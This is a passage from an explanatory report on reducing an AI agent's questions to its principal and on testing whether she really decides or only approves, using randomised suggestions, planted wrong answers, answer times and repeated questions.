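| Policy upkeep | Setting and reviewing policies adds 2 questions | 24 |
| Plans | 11 of the 22 remaining choices are foreseeable and fit into 4 plans | 17 |
| Machine check | It sends back 1% of the 308 choices settled without her | 20 |
| Batching | The 20 questions arrive in three batches | 20 |

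The largest-loss filter removes only a third here, compared with half in the model, because picking has already taken out many of the choices with small losses.

The remaining questions should be harder than average, so suppose each takes five minutes to answer instead of two. Twenty answers then take 100 minutes, and three interruptions add about 5 more, for a total of about an hour and three-quarters. The original 330 questions would have taken 11 hours, not counting interruptions.

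The result depends heavily on how much the policies cover. If they settle half of the 88 questions instead of three-quarters, 44 choices remain. If half of those are grouped into eight plans, and upkeep and checks stay the same, the principal gets 35 questions a day, which take about three hours to answer.

Most of the reduction comes from setting the deferral rule aside. In the main example, the agents choose for themselves in 242 of the 330 cases, and policies settle another 66. The principal decides the remaining 22, half of them as parts of a plan, as well as three that the machine check sends back.

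## Testing whether people are deciding or only approving

Even 20 questions a day are too many if the principal approves whatever the agent suggests without thinking about it. Her approval rate can't show whether she is doing this. A careful person refuses dangerous commands, so a very high approval rate for commands is at least a warning that she isn't checking them. But when neither option is better, she has no reason to refuse the one the agent suggests, so she could think hard about fifty suggestions and still accept them all.

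Even for ordinary prompts, frequent approval isn't always a sign of fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users both auto-approve and interrupt their agents more often.

Researchers who study reliance on AI usually need a benchmark. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to the prediction a person made before seeing the AI's, and compares the person's results with the best anyone could achieve by combining the two predictions. No such benchmark exists for a choice between sorbet and pie, so a designer must either use tests that work without a correct answer or plant questions that have one.

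### Randomising the suggestion

Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide which of two incomparable options, A or B, to suggest. Someone who weighs the options for herself will choose A equally often whichever one the agent suggests. Let s be the share of answers that would follow the suggestion whichever option it was, and let a be the share of the other answers that are A.

1. When the agent suggests A, the answers that follow the suggestion all choose A, and so does a fraction a of the rest. The total is s + (1 − s)a.
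2. When the agent suggests B, only the rest can choose A. The total is (1 − s)a.
3. Subtracting the second total from the first leaves s.

**P(choose A when A is suggested) − P(choose A when B is suggested) = s**

If a principal chooses A 80% of the time when the agent suggests A and 20% of the time when it suggests B, then s is 60%. The other 40% of her answers split evenly between A and B. With 100 questions for each suggestion, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or about 6 points, so the true value of s is probably between 49% and 71%.

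An agent will seldom ask about the same two options 200 times, but the designer can pool different questions. If each option is equally likely to be the suggestion, half of the answers that ignore it will match it by luck. The approval rate is then s + (1 − s) ÷ 2, which rearranges to

**s = 2 × approval rate − 1**

In the example, the principal approves 80% of the suggestions, which again gives an s of 60%. The approval rate can therefore be used to estimate s when the suggestions are random. An approval rate of 97% would put s at 94%. If the agent had instead suggested whatever it predicted she would choose, a 97% approval rate could come from someone who made every decision herself.

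Economists use similar reasoning to study defaults. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, imagine a company that asks customers for permission to use their data. If 65% give permission when sharing is the default and 40% do when it isn't, 25% go along with whichever default they are given. Of the other 75%, about 53% want to share.

That calculation assumes that nobody rejects the default just because it is the default. If 60% of answers follow an agent's suggestion regardless of what it is and 10% go against it regardless, the two arms differ by only 50 points.

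A low s doesn't prove the principal is thinking, either. If she always clicks the option at the top of the screen and the agent randomises the order separately from the suggestion, her s will be zero.

### What following the suggestion means

A high s can come from deliberate trust as well as inattention. The principal may read both options carefully, find neither better, and so choose the suggested one.

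An experiment on moral advice suggests that inattention is not the whole explanation. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, gave 1,851 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, along with randomly assigned advice from ChatGPT for or against the sacrifice. They analysed only the 767 people who could later identify the advice and who gave it, and these people's judgments still shifted towards the advice. The size of the effect is less certain, because people who follow advice may also be more likely to remember it.

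Suggestions probably influence people more on some kinds of questions than on others. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's, but not on every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were harder to change. A designer should therefore estimate s separately for different kinds of questions, such as hotels and family matters, although each estimate will then be based on fewer answers.

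For small choices, it may not matter much why s is high. Whether the principal trusts the agent or isn't reading, most of her answers only repeat the result of the coin toss, which the agent could have acted on without asking her. The reason matters more if she is also checking the suggestions for serious mistakes, since that check may be worth her time.

The agent should tell her in advance that some suggestions are random. "I suggest Lisbon" implies that the agent has a reason, and she may follow the suggestion because she thinks the agent has learned her tastes. The agent needn't mark which suggestions are random, because she would ignore the marked ones. The warning may lower s by making her more careful. That is a benefit if the test runs all the time, but it makes the result misleading if the test runs for only a week.

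The trigger for asking sometimes fires when a person has a clear preference, and a random suggestion can then lead her to the option she likes less. The test should therefore use only small, reversible choices. For a choice of career or school, the agent should list the options without suggesting one.

### Planting questions that have a wrong answer

Suppose the agent offers two seats on the same flight, identical except that one costs $80 more, and suggests the more expensive one. If the principal accepts, the agent books nothing and tells her that the question was a test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls such planted errors canaries and suggests that a missed one could trigger a break or retraining. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives its human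 reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether they disagree.

Airports already plant items on a large scale. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of 1–4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

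They measured how many plants it takes to distinguish good screeners from bad ones reliably. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. Reaching the usual minimum of 0.7 took 125 plants per screener on average. Reaching 0.8, which they recommend when a score has consequences for the screener, took 214.

This is practical for screeners because they see enough bags to get an average of 345 plants each half-year. The airport aimed to put plants in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a principal who answers 20 questions a day would see about three plants a week and need almost a year and a half to see 214. With one plant per hundred questions, she would need more than four years to see that many.

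Finding out whether one principal misses many planted questions takes fewer of them than ranking many people does. If she misses 10 out of 20, the standard error is 11 points, so her true miss rate is probably above a quarter. Five planted questions are too few, because someone who catches 80% has a 26% chance of missing at least two of the five. If the AI asks 20 questions a day and one of them is planted, a rough result takes a month. A company that only wants an average across its users can plant far fewer per person. Anthropic planted one dangerous command per session, but with 1,053 testers the standard error of its overall result was only about 1 point.

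More frequent plants give results sooner, but they also change people's behaviour. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look at more objects and take longer to say that nothing is there. Plants in a fifth of an agent's questions might therefore make the principal look more attentive than she would be without them. Airports welcome this effect, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that they use plants partly to make threats less rare and to give screeners feedback.

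Plants can also be too easy. In Buser and colleagues' data, the number of plants needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, probably because most screeners were by then catching nearly all of them. Screeners who caught more plants also did better in covert tests, where people tried to smuggle real weapons or fake bombs through the checkpoint. But overall, screeners caught a smaller share of these items than of the plants. Similarly, an $80 difference in price is easier to notice than the fact that a hotel is next to a former employer.

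A principal who catches a plant has read enough to spot an obvious mistake, but she might catch every plant and still follow the suggestion whenever nothing looks wrong. Someone who clicks at random has an s of zero but misses half the plants, so a designer needs both tests.

### Answer times, requests and reasons

Answer times are easy to collect. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work gets more complex. Someone who answers a 200-word question in two seconds has not read it in that time, but she may have seen it the evening before and thought about it since. Someone who takes ten minutes may have been interrupted by a phone call rather than thinking about the question.

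Average review times can hide uneven attention. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager who looks closely at candidates the software scores "green" but only glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. His average time would make him look fairly careful. Comparing a person's review times by type of suggestion would reveal the difference.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether people make more requests for information as the stakes rise. These requests may be a sign of thought, though people can check work without learning anything from it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that produced no evidence about the defect, and some misread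 evidence that revealed it. When options are incomparable, a request is better evidence of thought if it concerns a difference between them, such as one hotel's cancellation terms.

People's own explanations can mislead even when they are sincere. In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but the judgments they said they would have made differed according to which advice they had received.

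All of these measures lose value when people have a reason to look good on them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A worker who knows that fast answers count against her can wait ten seconds before clicking. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

### Asking again with the order changed

The agent can repeat a question a few weeks later with the options in the opposite order. When neither option is better, both answers can be right, so a changed answer isn't proof that the principal made a mistake, as it would be if one option were better. Even the rational person in the model by Benavoli and colleagues sometimes reverses her choice, and Chang allows people to undo their commitments.

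An unchanged answer is also weak evidence that the principal thought about the choice, since she may just remember what she said before. Goldin and Reck point out that when people see the same choice presented in two ways, the sequence itself may affect their answers.

The direction of the changes is more useful than their number. Suppose the agent asks 100 questions twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, and randomly decides which order to use first. The principal chooses the same option both times in 50 cases, whichever option is on top in 35, and whichever is on the bottom in 15. If her changes had nothing to do with the order, the top and bottom counts should be about equal. The gap of 20 points estimates the share of her answers that follow position, with a standard error of about 7 points. The other 30 changes are not evidence of carelessness.

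### A monitoring routine

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to decide in advance what they would have to observe to conclude that a human check works. For a deferral rule, the agent should record the following for each question:

- the options, their order, and which one it suggested
- whether the suggestion was random and whether the question was a plant or a repeat
- the answer, the time it took, and any request for more information
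- the kind of choice and how many questions came before it that day

The agent can randomise its suggestions on all small, reversible choices, and the designer can estimate s after every 200 answers. Collecting 200 answers takes about two weeks at 20 suitable questions a day, but about three months at three a day. One question in 20 can be a plant during the first month and again after any major change to the agent, and one in 50 at other times. Another one in 50 can be a repeat.

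No study has established cutoffs for these tests, so the ones below are only a starting point.

| Share that follows the suggestion | Plants missed | Answers | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Under a third | Any | She reads, but lets the agent settle most choices | Let the agent pick, or remove the suggestion if she wants to decide |
| Above 50% | Over a third | Any | She approves without reading | Halve the number of questions and test again |
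| Below 20% | Over a third | Any | She clicks by position or at random | Check the layout, then halve the number of questions |
| Below 20% | Under a third | Nearly always favor the same consideration, such as price | She has a clear preference that the agent hasn't learned | Narrow the trigger, or offer her a standing policy |
| Below 20% | Under a third | Vary | She is probably deciding | Keep asking |

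Results between 20% and 50% need another 200 answers before any change. If halving the number of questions doesn't reduce s or the share of plants missed, overload was probably not the cause. The agent should then stop asking about that kind of choice unless the principal says she wants to keep making it.

An agent that makes decisions about other people has less freedom to stop asking. Under draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision with serious effects, such as refusing someone credit, counts as solely automated unless a person with the authority to change it reviews it before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough. If tests show that a manager is rubber-stamping such decisions, the employer has to ensure that she properly reviews them or apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.
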